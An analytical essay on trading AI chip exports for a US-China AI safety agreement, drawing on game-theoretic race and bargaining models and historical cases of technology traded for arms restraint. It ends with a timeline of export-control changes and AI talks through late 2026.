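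Trading chips for a safety agreement itself shifts the balance of power, because the chips strengthen the country that receives them. Fearon describes the same problem with strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, largely because it expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more. The two countries then fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

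Small concessions are safer than large ones. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which one country gives up territory bit by bit, and each transfer changes the military odds only slightly. The countries never fight, because at each step the weaker one prefers a slightly worse peace to war. Fighting starts only if a single transfer, such as that of a mountain pass, changes the odds sharply. In a version of the model where war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, Powell calculates that the odds must jump by at least 25 percentage points to make fighting certain.

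Chips are better suited than mountain passes to this kind of gradual exchange, which strengthens the case for trading them in instalments, because Washington can license them a few thousand at a time. The danger is that if a certain amount of computing power let a country train a model that could take over most AI research, the shipment that brought China to that amount would matter far more than the earlier ones, and nobody might have noticed the threshold.

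### Whether close races are more dangerous

In the example, the chance of disaster is 10 percent however close the race is, but Anthropic argues that competitors in a close race take less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a similar idea.

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster and every team's payoff is 0. Otherwise, the winner's payoff is 1, and each other team's is 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

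Suppose one of two teams is ahead by 0.3, both know it, and their enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.3, which gives slightly less than a 30 percent chance of a good outcome. Letting the leader win is worth 0.3 to the follower, because it gives a 60 percent chance of a result the follower values at 0.5. The follower therefore has no reason to lower its safety level. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would gain by overtaking it. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

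In the model, a wider lead makes the leader more careful, as Anthropic argues, but greater enmity makes it less careful, which supports the critics of the controls. A policy can therefore widen the lead and still make the race more dangerous. For example, if stricter controls widened the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Nobody can measure these quantities for the United States and China, so the model can't show which effect is larger.

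Enmity also has a large effect on the overall risk. With two teams whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, two thirds of races end in disaster at an enmity of 1, compared with about 42 percent at an enmity of 0.5. With five teams and an enmity of 1, five sixths of races end in disaster.

If close races are more dangerous, selling chips in the bargaining example gives both countries a stronger reason to agree but leaves them worse off if they don't. Suppose a sale makes the odds even and raises the chance of disaster from 10 to 20 percent. Each country's expected payoff from racing is then zero, and the surplus from a deal rises from 60 to 100. A government that doubts it will get an agreement should therefore worry more about a close race than a government that expects to sign one.

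Real followers may not give up as calmly as those in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. The unsafe move also earned more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

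The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so. Players also tended to choose it more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead, though this result was only just statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. This is weak evidence that a wide lead could make the leader more careful and the follower more reckless. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both countries.

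### Whether a leader would slow down

A leader with time to slow down might still not do so. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two companies that can each race, slow down or stop at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more advanced company gets ahead of the safety research, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. The two economists think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

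The companies' behavior depends mostly on the size of the risk. They race if it is low, but if it is high, racing throughout is no longer an equilibrium, meaning that at least one company would gain by changing course. The leader may then slow to the pace of safety research until the follower catches up, and then they advance side by side. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, depending on what each company expects from the other. In one intermediate case, the leader expects its rival to keep racing even after catching up. The leader would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, so it races.

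In this model, successful restraint ends in parity because the leader lets its rival catch up. A chip sale therefore looks less foolish than in the bargaining example, but only if Washington can count on China to slow down once it catches up. If safety research is too far behind, the leader keeps racing and stays ahead despite the danger.

Even a two-year lead might be too short for the slowdown that safety requires. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three companies racing from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The companies take 18 months if they race and 69 if they all follow a rule chosen for their joint benefit, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting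 group, so these numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts.

The rule adds 51 months, more than twice the longest lead McGuire hopes for, so even that lead could cover only part of the slowdown. American companies would also have to follow a common rule, since in Gan's model one company's restraint achieves much less. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it sets no limit on speed.

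### Inspections and warning time

The closeness of the race may make verification easier or harder. Inspections have to catch cheating without exposing secrets that the inspecting country could exploit. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that sometimes no level of inspection does both, so the two countries keep arming even though an agreement would save them money.

How much monitoring an agreement needs depends on how quickly cheating could succeed and how much it would matter if it did. Coe and Vaynman compare a limit of 100 nuclear weapons with a complete ban. A few hidden weapons would matter less under the limit, so it needs less monitoring. By the same logic, an AI agreement should need more monitoring when the countries are nearly level, since a modest secret advance could change which of them is ahead.

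A wide gap causes other difficulties, because a weaker country may fear what inspectors would find. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to confirm that Germany stayed weaker. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s partly because it thought the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American investigators later found that Iraq had no banned weapons left to hide.

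*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) deals more directly with chips. It models an agreement between the United States and China, or any leader and follower, to pause AI development while safety research continues. In the model, a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. At the start, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, but there is less left to learn as the gap closes. The leader therefore has up to a year to discover secret progress and respond.

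If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, however, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Selling chips to China before a pause would therefore make the pause harder to police. Here a lead helps for a different reason from McGuire's. The weaker country is easier to rely on because it would take longer to benefit from cheating.

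Warning time also shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips and could advance faster if they cheated. After two years, the follower could catch up in less than six months. In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth after about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, this happens after about 32 months. If it costs twice as much, the agreement isn't worthwhile even at the start. An agreement that also froze each country's stock of chips should last longer.

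Gan's result depends on several assumptions that favour a lead. Gan assumes a fixed window of 12 months for cheating by the leader instead of deriving it from the size of the lead. But China would also need time to respond if the United States cheated, and a country already ahead could probably reach a decisive advantage sooner. In the model, equal countries can still cooperate if a cheater would need a lead of about seven months or more to gain a decisive advantage. The model includes the cost of monitoring but not the secrets that inspectors might learn.

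Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new models for a long time before releasing them. Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, if two teams with an enmity of 1 know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, half of races end in disaster instead of two thirds. The results differ because these teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages them to take risks. In a long competition, the same knowledge lets each side threaten to resume racing if the other cheats, so openness is more likely to help an agreement than to hurt it.

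### Two treaties

Both unequal and roughly equal powers have reached agreements. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and other capital ships of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. These limits were roughly proportional to the strength of the existing fleets.

Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage. American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's instructions from Tokyo, so the American negotiators knew the delegation could settle for 60. Japan also received a promise that the United States and Britain would build no new fortifications on many of their islands in the western Pacific. After years of resentment at home over the unequal ratio, Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

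The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in May 1972 with two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty set equal limits on missile defences. A five-year interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. It left the Soviet Union with more launchers, but the United States had more warheads and more long-range bombers, neither of which the agreement covered.

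The Soviet Union rejected an American proposal for a missile freeze in 1964, when it was well behind, but accepted limits in 1972, when the two countries were roughly equal. This seems to support the critics of chip controls, who expect the weaker country to refuse a deal that preserves its weakness.

But by 1972 the United States could also count Soviet missiles without inspections, which is how Coe and Vaynman explain the different outcomes. Parity and easier verification arrived together, so we can't tell from the two negotiations which mattered more. The governments had other motives too. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that President Nixon's negotiators sought disarmament, stability and American advantage at the same time. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) adds that both superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics.

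Both treaties lost a member after circumstances changed. Japan left the naval treaty when it was no longer content with three fifths of the American tonnage. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, because it wanted to build missile defences against other countries. These withdrawals fit the argument that shifts in power undermine agreements, though neither country left for that reason alone.

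Comparing two successes is also a poor test because it leaves out failed talks. The missile freeze of 1964 failed under a wide American lead, and the talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, when the superpowers were roughly equal. Attempts at restraint have therefore succeeded and failed both with a wide lead and near parity.

The period between the world wars offers a somewhat better comparison, since many of the same governments negotiated over several kinds of weapon. They limited capital ships, which their spies could count, but reached no such agreement on armies or air forces, where limits would have required intrusive inspections. Verification seems to explain that difference better than the balance of power does. Most proposals to cap AI training would need inspectors inside data centres, so negotiators would face the same problem even if the lead were the ideal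 size for restraint.

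## Earlier cases in which technology was traded for restraint

The closest precedent for trading AI chips for a safety agreement is a 1990s dispute over supercomputers, since the naval and missile treaties didn't depend on one member selling technology to another. Russia wanted American supercomputers for its nuclear weapons laboratories and said that the United States had promised to supply them if Russia signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The United States denied making any such promise.

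### Computers in place of nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United States and Russia signed on 24 September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Nuclear weapons deteriorate with age, and before the ban a laboratory could explode one to check whether the design still worked. Under the ban, laboratories would have to rely on old test data, experiments without a nuclear explosion, and computer simulation. The United States had set up a programme for this. Russia also had decades of test data, but its computers were much weaker.

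Washington controlled computer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), much as it now controls AI chips. In early 1994 the limit for exports without a licence was 260 MTOPS. *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (Diamond, 1997) reports that the Clinton administration raised the limit steeply in October 1995 at the urging of American manufacturers. After that, exporters to Russia, China, India and some other countries needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military or involved in proliferation, and above 7,000 MTOPS if the buyer was civilian. Officials expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available abroad within two years. They could still refuse a licence for a computer of any speed if it was for nuclear weapons work.

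These limits appear in *Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a statement from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The statement also estimates what the Russian laboratories already had. The table compares these figures with the machines in dispute.

| Computer or limit | MTOPS |
| --- | --- |
| Fast desktop computer, 1997 | about 300 |
| Licence limit for military buyers in Russia, 1995 | 2,000 |
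| Best computer the Russian laboratories were likely to have, 1996 | about 3,500 |
| Licence limit for civilian buyers in Russia, 1995 | 7,000 |
| IBM system that Russia bought without a licence | about 10,000 |
| Convex machine that Russia requested | about 34,500 |

A single Nvidia H100 performs roughly 30,000 times as many operations a second as the Convex machine, though simpler ones.

In late 1995 two American manufacturers, reportedly Convex and IBM, applied for licences to sell computers to the laboratories Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, with the stated purpose of monitoring pollution. In early summer 1996 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, asked the US energy secretary for a much faster computer, the Convex SPP 2000. He said openly that it would help maintain Russia's nuclear weapons, while the other computers would do civilian work at the same laboratories. The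 SPP 2000 was more than six times as fast as what the Russians probably had, even by the manufacturer's figure of 22,275 MTOPS, which Harold Johnson, a GAO official, gave Congress in April 1997.

The 1995 policy listed safeguards that Washington could attach to a sale. The buyer might have to limit who used the computer, hand over its logs and results, accept remote electronic monitoring, or let American inspectors review the programs on site. Several of these ideas have returned in proposals for monitoring AI chips. But a simulation that checks an old warhead looks much like one that helps design a new one, and Lelyveld (1999) reported for Radio Free Europe that American officials had concluded they couldn't tell which the Russians were running. Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group on nuclear exports, told Lelyveld that nobody had ever devised an effective safeguard for supercomputers.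 Mikhailov gave the doubters some support in January 1997, when he announced that Russia would obey the test ban and design its new warheads by simulation, according to Risk Report's *Russia’s Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*.

The United States was willing to help Russia keep its weapons safe and secure, as long as the work stayed unclassified and didn't improve the weapons. An American laboratory official told the GAO that the joint projects under discussion didn't need exported supercomputers. In October 1996 the Commerce Department blocked the sales without formally refusing them, by returning the licence applications and saying it knew too little about how the laboratories would use the machines. In December the State Department told the Russian ministry that the exports were inconsistent with American policy.

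### The disputed promise

Russian officials gave differing accounts of what the Americans had promised. That December, one of them said Washington had pledged two supercomputers in return for Russia's signature (the Jamestown Foundation's *Russians Cry "Foul" After Ban on Computer Sales*). In a weaker version, American negotiators had only hinted in 1995 that the technology would become available if Russia signed (Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Seek Compromise Over Disputed Computers*). Vladislav Petrov, the atomic energy ministry's head of information, said Moscow had signed on the understanding that it would get American technology for simulated tests. He added that the Indians had warned the Russians they would be cheated (Outlook India's *Access Denied*).

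State Department spokesman James Rubin replied in October 1997 that American negotiators had never said anything that could be "fairly construed as indicating a US commitment" to provide such computers. They had offered unclassified scientific exchanges, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase* (1997).

Both sides may have been sincere. The two governments discussed cooperation on the safety of their weapons while they negotiated the treaty, and a Russian official could have thought an offer of scientific cooperation included computers. But the Russians cited no written promise, and a ministry that badly wanted the computers had a motive to remember a hint as a pledge. If Washington ever trades chips for a safety agreement, it would do well to put in writing which chips it will provide, how many and to whom.

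### The unlicensed sales

The laboratories got American computers anyway. In September 1996 Silicon Graphics, a Californian company, shipped four servers worth $650,000 to Chelyabinsk-70 without a licence. The laboratory had told the company it would use them to model radioactive water pollution. Each ran at 3,000 to 4,400 MTOPS, slow enough that a civilian buyer wouldn't have needed a licence. Silicon Graphics said it hadn't known that Chelyabinsk-70 was a nuclear site. The Risk Report found that a Commerce Department guide for exporters had listed the laboratory's product line as "development of nuclear weapons" the year before the shipment.

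IBM's Russian subsidiary sold 17 computers to Arzamas-16 for $2.1 million, with the help of two Russian companies. The Jamestown Foundation's *Expose About Russian Purchase of Advanced U.S. Computers* reports that IBM had built the first 16 in Germany and that they went through Amsterdam, supposedly to a Russian software firm. Mikhailov revealed at a press conference in January 1997 that Russia had acquired American machines. Johnson told Congress that Chelyabinsk-70 could link its new computers into a cluster of about 9,000 MTOPS, and that Russia's other purchases could bring the total to about 14,000.

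The American refusal to allow direct sales can't have prompted most of Russia's purchases, although Lelyveld writes that Russia felt justified in smuggling the computers once officials had barred such sales. Silicon Graphics shipped its servers in September, and IBM's subsidiary sold 16 of its 17 machines that month, before the Commerce Department returned the applications in mid-October. The ministry may instead have lost patience after months of waiting.

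Washington demanded the computers back. Russia refused and for more than two years also denied American requests to inspect them. Congress responded to the diversion in November 1997 by reversing part of the 1995 relaxation, which made legal trade harder for every other buyer in countries such as Russia. Its amendment provided for officials to review sales above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries and to check on the machines every year after delivery.

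In July 1998 IBM's subsidiary pleaded guilty, admitting it had "reason to believe" the laboratory would use the machines for nuclear or military purposes. It paid $8.5 million in criminal penalties and $171,000 in civil penalties, about four times the value of the sale, according to Arms Control Today's *IBM Fined $8.67 Million for Supercomputer Sale*. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that Silicon Graphics had pleaded guilty in 2003 and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines and $182,000 in civil penalties.

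The two governments settled the IBM dispute in September 1999. Russia kept the 16 computers but moved them to a civilian "open computing center" in Sarov, formerly Arzamas-16, where a joint programme gave weapons scientists other work (Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*). Mikhailov had suggested something similar two years earlier. Russia had said in 1998 that it didn't know where the seventeenth computer was.

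By then the computers were no longer exceptional. In July 1999 President Clinton had announced new limits that would let civilian buyers in Russia get computers rated at up to 12,300 MTOPS, more powerful than the disputed IBM system. Howard Diamond of the Arms Control Association told Lelyveld that the machines in Sarov no longer mattered. The refusal had delayed Russia's access to this level of computing by three years at most, and by less in practice because of the unlicensed sales.

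### Whether Russia kept the test ban

During the quarrel, Petrov said that the ministry could resume live tests if it had no other choice, and an unnamed parliamentary source suggested that Russia might not ratify the treaty. Russia ratified it in 2000, the year after the US Senate voted it down. The treaty has never come into force because it still needs ratification by the United States, China and several other countries.

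President Putin revoked Russia's ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty in November 2023 to match the American position (Kuramitsu, *Russia ‘Deratifies’ Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 2023). Russia remained a signatory and said it would keep its moratorium on tests unless the United States tested first. That condition became more important in October 2025, when President Trump announced that American testing would resume. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article for the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, describes the major nuclear powers' moratorium as now in question.

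Russia has refrained from large nuclear test explosions for about three decades. The CIA concluded in 1999 that it couldn't accurately monitor very small Russian tests, and American officials have since accused Russia of carrying some out.

The computers probably don't explain this restraint. Russia's moratorium dates from the early 1990s, before anyone discussed supercomputers. Kazakhstan had closed one of the two main Soviet test sites in 1991, Russia was short of money, and the United States stopped testing in 1992. When Putin revoked the ratification, he complained about the Senate's failure to ratify, not about computers.

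Still, by the time Russia ratified the ban, its laboratories had used American machines, and Washington had agreed to let the machines stay in the country. Supporters of export controls can point out that Russia signed before it received a licence for any of the computers it wanted, though critics can answer that it may have signed because it expected to get them.

The quarrel over the computers also did little damage to other cooperation. In February 1997, a month after Mikhailov's press conference, a Russian-American commission agreed on three joint scientific projects on the safety and reliability of nuclear weapons. This is some evidence for keeping safety work separate from export disputes, although Rubin later threatened to let the dispute affect wider cooperation.

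The test ban made computers more valuable to Russia because simulation was the best substitute for the tests it had given up. A cap on the size of AI training runs could make chips more valuable in the same way. A company that couldn't train a bigger model would have more reason to buy chips for experiments below the cap, or to run its existing models longer on each problem. Beijing could then argue that a government asking it to accept the cap should also sell it the chips it needs to work within that limit.

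### Peaceful nuclear technology for non-nuclear states

The text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty includes an exchange of technology for restraint. States without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire such weapons. In return, Article IV promises them help with peaceful nuclear technology. Suppliers have since provided research reactors, power stations, fuel and training.

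Most non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons. In the treaty's first fifty years, only North Korea left it and built them, though Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while members. India, which never joined, made its first nuclear explosive in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

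The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued in 2009 that India's case was part of a pattern. He collected more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they faced a military threat. In his analysis, even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a power reactor, increased the risk. A country with trained people and working facilities can build a bomb more cheaply, so its leaders are more likely to try.

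Other scholars disputed how much civilian help matters. Matthew Kroenig argued that the danger came mainly from sensitive assistance, such as bomb designs or plants for enriching uranium and separating plutonium. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian help first. Fuhrmann tried to allow for this statistically, but a government's secret intentions are hard to measure.

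Nicholas Miller raised a different objection in 2017, when he studied nuclear power programmes rather than cooperation agreements and found the link with weapons overstated. Nuclear power makes a country more capable of building a bomb. But it also attracts foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons programme easier to discover, and it gives the country more to lose if suppliers impose sanctions. In the mid-1970s, for example, the United States got South Korea to give up a reprocessing plant it wanted to buy from France, partly by threatening South Korea's supply of civilian nuclear technology.

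Miller's argument is probably the best historical support for Jensen Huang's similar claim that chip sales give Washington influence through dependence. But South Korea also depended on American troops for its defence, and inspectors visited its reactors, whereas China has no such protector, restricts its own purchases of American chips, and has no inspectors in its data centres. Fuhrmann's warning applies more readily to AI, since a data centre and the engineers who run it would be useful to a government that later decided to break an agreement.

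Neither body of research shows that Article IV caused the restraint. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and many other members lacked both a threat that would justify building a bomb and the money to build one. Some of these countries would have stayed non-nuclear without any offer of reactors.

### China's pledge on nuclear trade with Iran

Washington has traded technology for Chinese restraint before. In 1985 the two governments signed an agreement to let American companies sell China nuclear power technology. Congress made it conditional on the president certifying China's conduct on proliferation, which no president did for more than twelve years.

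At the time of Jiang Zemin's state visit to Washington in October 1997, China gave the United States a confidential written assurance that it would start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. It would finish two small projects, a research reactor and a factory for zirconium, a metal that encases reactor fuel. It also dropped a plan to build Iran a plant for converting uranium into the gas used in enrichment. President Clinton made the certification in January 1998, and the 1985 agreement took effect that March.

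China seems to have largely kept this promise in the years that followed. Iran still built the conversion plant near Isfahan, using designs it had already received from China. China also continued to build reactors in Pakistan, which the promise didn't cover.

The order of events suited the United States, because China made its promises before American companies could sell to it. China didn't sign its first large contract with an American reactor company, for four Westinghouse reactors, until 2007. Throughout, the United States could have withheld licences if China had broken its promises, much as it could with chips sold in instalments.

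The deal resembles Sebastian Mallaby's proposal to trade chips for a pact on AI. In both, China promises to keep something dangerous from third parties without giving up anything it uses itself.

But giving up trade with Iran was a small sacrifice for China. Iran had trouble paying, and Beijing had already suspended a sale of two power reactors there. Jiang wanted a successful summit after the isolation that followed the Tiananmen killings of 1989, and he might have offered the pledge for the visit alone. China had also begun to take proliferation more seriously for its own reasons, and had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. The case shows that Beijing will sometimes accept a technology trade if it has to give up little and the promise is specific. Limiting its strongest AI models would be a much larger sacrifice.

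### Grinding machines and missile accuracy

Americans who oppose selling technology to rivals have long cited a 1972 sale to the Soviet Union. That year the US government licensed exports of the Centalign-B, a machine from the Bryant company of Vermont that grinds parts for miniature ball bearings. Missile guidance systems need very precise bearings, and the government had rejected Soviet requests to buy the machines for about twelve years. The Soviet Union eventually bought 164 of them for around $20 million.

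The sale was part of a wider policy. The May 1972 summit between President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, produced SALT I but also linked diplomacy with economics, as the Congressional Research Service (1973) noted. The Nixon administration hoped that trade would give Moscow a reason to show general restraint, but SALT I did not make the sale of the grinders conditional on how the Soviet Union developed its missiles.

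Soviet missiles became much more accurate during the 1970s, and by the end of the decade many Americans feared that they could destroy American missiles in their silos. *Exporting U.S. Technology*, published on the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly's website, calls the Bryant machines critically important for making the bearings in missile guidance systems. The improved accuracy did not violate SALT I, which limited launchers but not accuracy.

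It is doubtful that the grinders contributed much. The Soviet Union was already flight-testing its new missiles by 1973, so it must have done much of the design work before it got the machines. It had also made precision bearings for rocket gyroscopes under a programme that Stalin ordered in 1949, according to OK-Loza, the Russian manufacturer that grew out of that programme. The company has an interest in praising its own history, but given the date, it is hard to believe that Soviet engineers needed an American machine to begin. The machines may have let them produce good bearings faster and with less waste.

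The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes how Soviet agencies combined legal purchases of Western technology with theft, which makes it very hard to say what any single sale contributed. Washington also might not have been able to stop Moscow from buying similar machines elsewhere. *Technology and East-West Trade*, a 1979 study for Congress, found that the United States had lost much of its influence over its Western trading partners and could no longer impose a common policy on trade with communist countries. Washington is in a stronger position with AI chips because so few companies can make them.

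According to *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, critics in the 1970s also complained that American export controls paid too much attention to products and too little to skills and know-how. The same complaint applies to a policy that focuses on how many H200 chips are exported while Chinese developers learn by distilling American models.

If the grinders did help, the mistake was partly in the agreement. The two governments limited how many missile launchers they had while one sold the other a tool for making each missile more dangerous. A cap on AI training runs could have a similar gap, since it wouldn't stop a buyer of American chips from using them for military planning or cyberattacks.

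### Reagan's offer to share missile defences

In October 1986 President Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik. Reagan wanted to eliminate ballistic missiles and to develop a partly space-based defence against them, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Gorbachev feared that SDI would give the United States an advantage while both sides cut their missiles. He asked Reagan to confine the research to laboratories for ten years. Reagan offered instead to share SDI's benefits with the Soviet Union.

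According to the American record in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Gorbachev said he couldn't take this offer seriously. He said the United States wouldn't give his country oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories", and that sharing the products of high technology would take "a second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought its benefits wouldn't go to others.

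The next morning Reagan repeated his proposal for a binding treaty to share the research. He argued that the technology would threaten no one if everyone had it. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) shows that by then the two had agreed in principle to halve their strategic arsenals and to limit themselves to 100 medium-range warheads each outside Europe and none within it. But Gorbachev treated his proposals as a package, and the summit ended without an agreement because neither would compromise on SDI.

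No technology changed hands, so this case can't show what sharing would have done. But Gorbachev did use existing export controls as a reason to disbelieve a promise about future technology. It is unclear how much weight that reason carried. He told reporters that during deep cuts each side needed a guarantee that the other wouldn't develop a weapon giving it superiority, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). He would probably have wanted that guarantee even from a country that sold him dairy equipment without restriction.

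Gorbachev also changed his position while the export controls were still in place. In 1987 he dropped his demand that a treaty on medium-range missiles wait for a settlement on SDI, and he and Reagan signed the treaty that December. It contained no promise to share missile defences. The controls had made the American offer to share them hard to believe, but they didn't prevent an agreement whose terms each side could check for itself.

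Dario Amodei's 2024 plan includes an offer like Reagan's, to share the benefits of AI with adversaries that stop competing. Chinese officials can't buy this year's chips, so they have the same reason Gorbachev had to doubt that they would receive a share of something much more valuable.

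## What happened to US-China AI talks when the controls changed

Gorbachev signed a missile treaty while the export controls he had complained about stayed in force. Chinese leaders have likewise complained about American controls and then endorsed statements on AI without getting the controls eased, though they have promised far less than Gorbachev did.

Between October 2022 and November 2026, the United States made eleven main changes to its controls on technology for China, seven that tightened them and four that loosened them. The table lists these changes alongside the AI talks.

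| Date | Change in American controls | AI talks and Chinese responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips | No formal AI talks |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits on chips | A month later, Biden and Xi agree to start AI talks |
| May 2024 | No major change | Talks in Geneva end without commitments |
| November 2024 | No major change | Biden and Xi endorse human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
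| December 2024 | New controls on high-bandwidth memory | China bans exports of several minerals to the United States |
| January and April 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule; halt to H20 sales | No formal AI talks |
| May and July 2025 | End of the Diffusion Rule; return of H20 sales | No formal AI talks |
| September 2025 | Restrictions on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | China announces sweeping rare-earth controls |
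| November 2025 | Suspension of the subsidiaries rule | China suspends its own measures; no formal AI talks |
| January 2026 | Opening to H200 sales | No formal AI talks for several months |
| May 2026 | No major change | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Beijing but sign nothing |
| September 2026 | No major change | First session of an AI dialogue; plans for an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access to chips | Three days later, Trump and Xi discuss AI safeguards in Shenzhen |

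### From Woodside to Lima

Four weeks after the US tightened its chip export controls in October 2023, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed to start talks on the dangers of AI. Xi seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

The Geneva meeting in May 2024 was a disappointment. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Former Biden administration officials say that Chinese officials tied progress on AI safety to the removal of the controls, The Korea Times reports. Complaints about the controls at the meeting don't show that China made their removal a condition, and the former officials aren't neutral, since they had hoped the meeting would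 succeed.

If Beijing did set a condition in Geneva, the condition didn't cover every agreement. Six months later, in Lima, Xi endorsed the statement on nuclear weapons although Washington had lifted none of the chip controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later called the statement "a breaking of the seal". He also said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". By his account, the controls are one reason for Chinese suspicion, but Beijing would probably distrust American proposals for limits even without them.

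Despite the goodwill from Lima, BIS tightened the controls again less than three weeks later, and China retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use all three.

### Minerals and the Busan truce

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue, but it didn't seem particularly interested. That probably explains the lack of formal talks in 2025 better than any change in chip policy does. The administration stopped H20 sales in April and allowed them again in July, and neither decision led to formal talks.

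In September 2025 Washington extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. On 9 October China responded with controls on rare earths and battery materials. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October and agreed to cut tariffs and pause other trade measures for a year. The Business Times reports in *China suspends ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony to US* that in early November China suspended its October controls and its December 2024 ban on mineral exports to the US.

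The truce favoured Washington in one respect, because China suspended its mineral ban while the Biden chip controls that had prompted it remained. But Washington gave up the subsidiaries rule and some tariffs, partly under pressure from Chinese mineral controls, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium.

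The truce didn't cover AI safety, but it made room for the three summits of 2026 at which Trump and Xi discussed it.

### The H200 and the alarm over Mythos

In January 2026 BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China. If looser controls alone made Beijing more willing to cooperate on AI, some sign of it might have appeared in the following weeks, but formal talks didn't resume. Officials did begin to discuss an emergency channel that spring, though they had a more obvious reason than the looser controls.

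In April Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company kept it from the public. The model alarmed both governments, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that this alarm had prompted quiet discussions before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Sullivan said the administration's attitude had "all changed in the past few weeks". But Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, still saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

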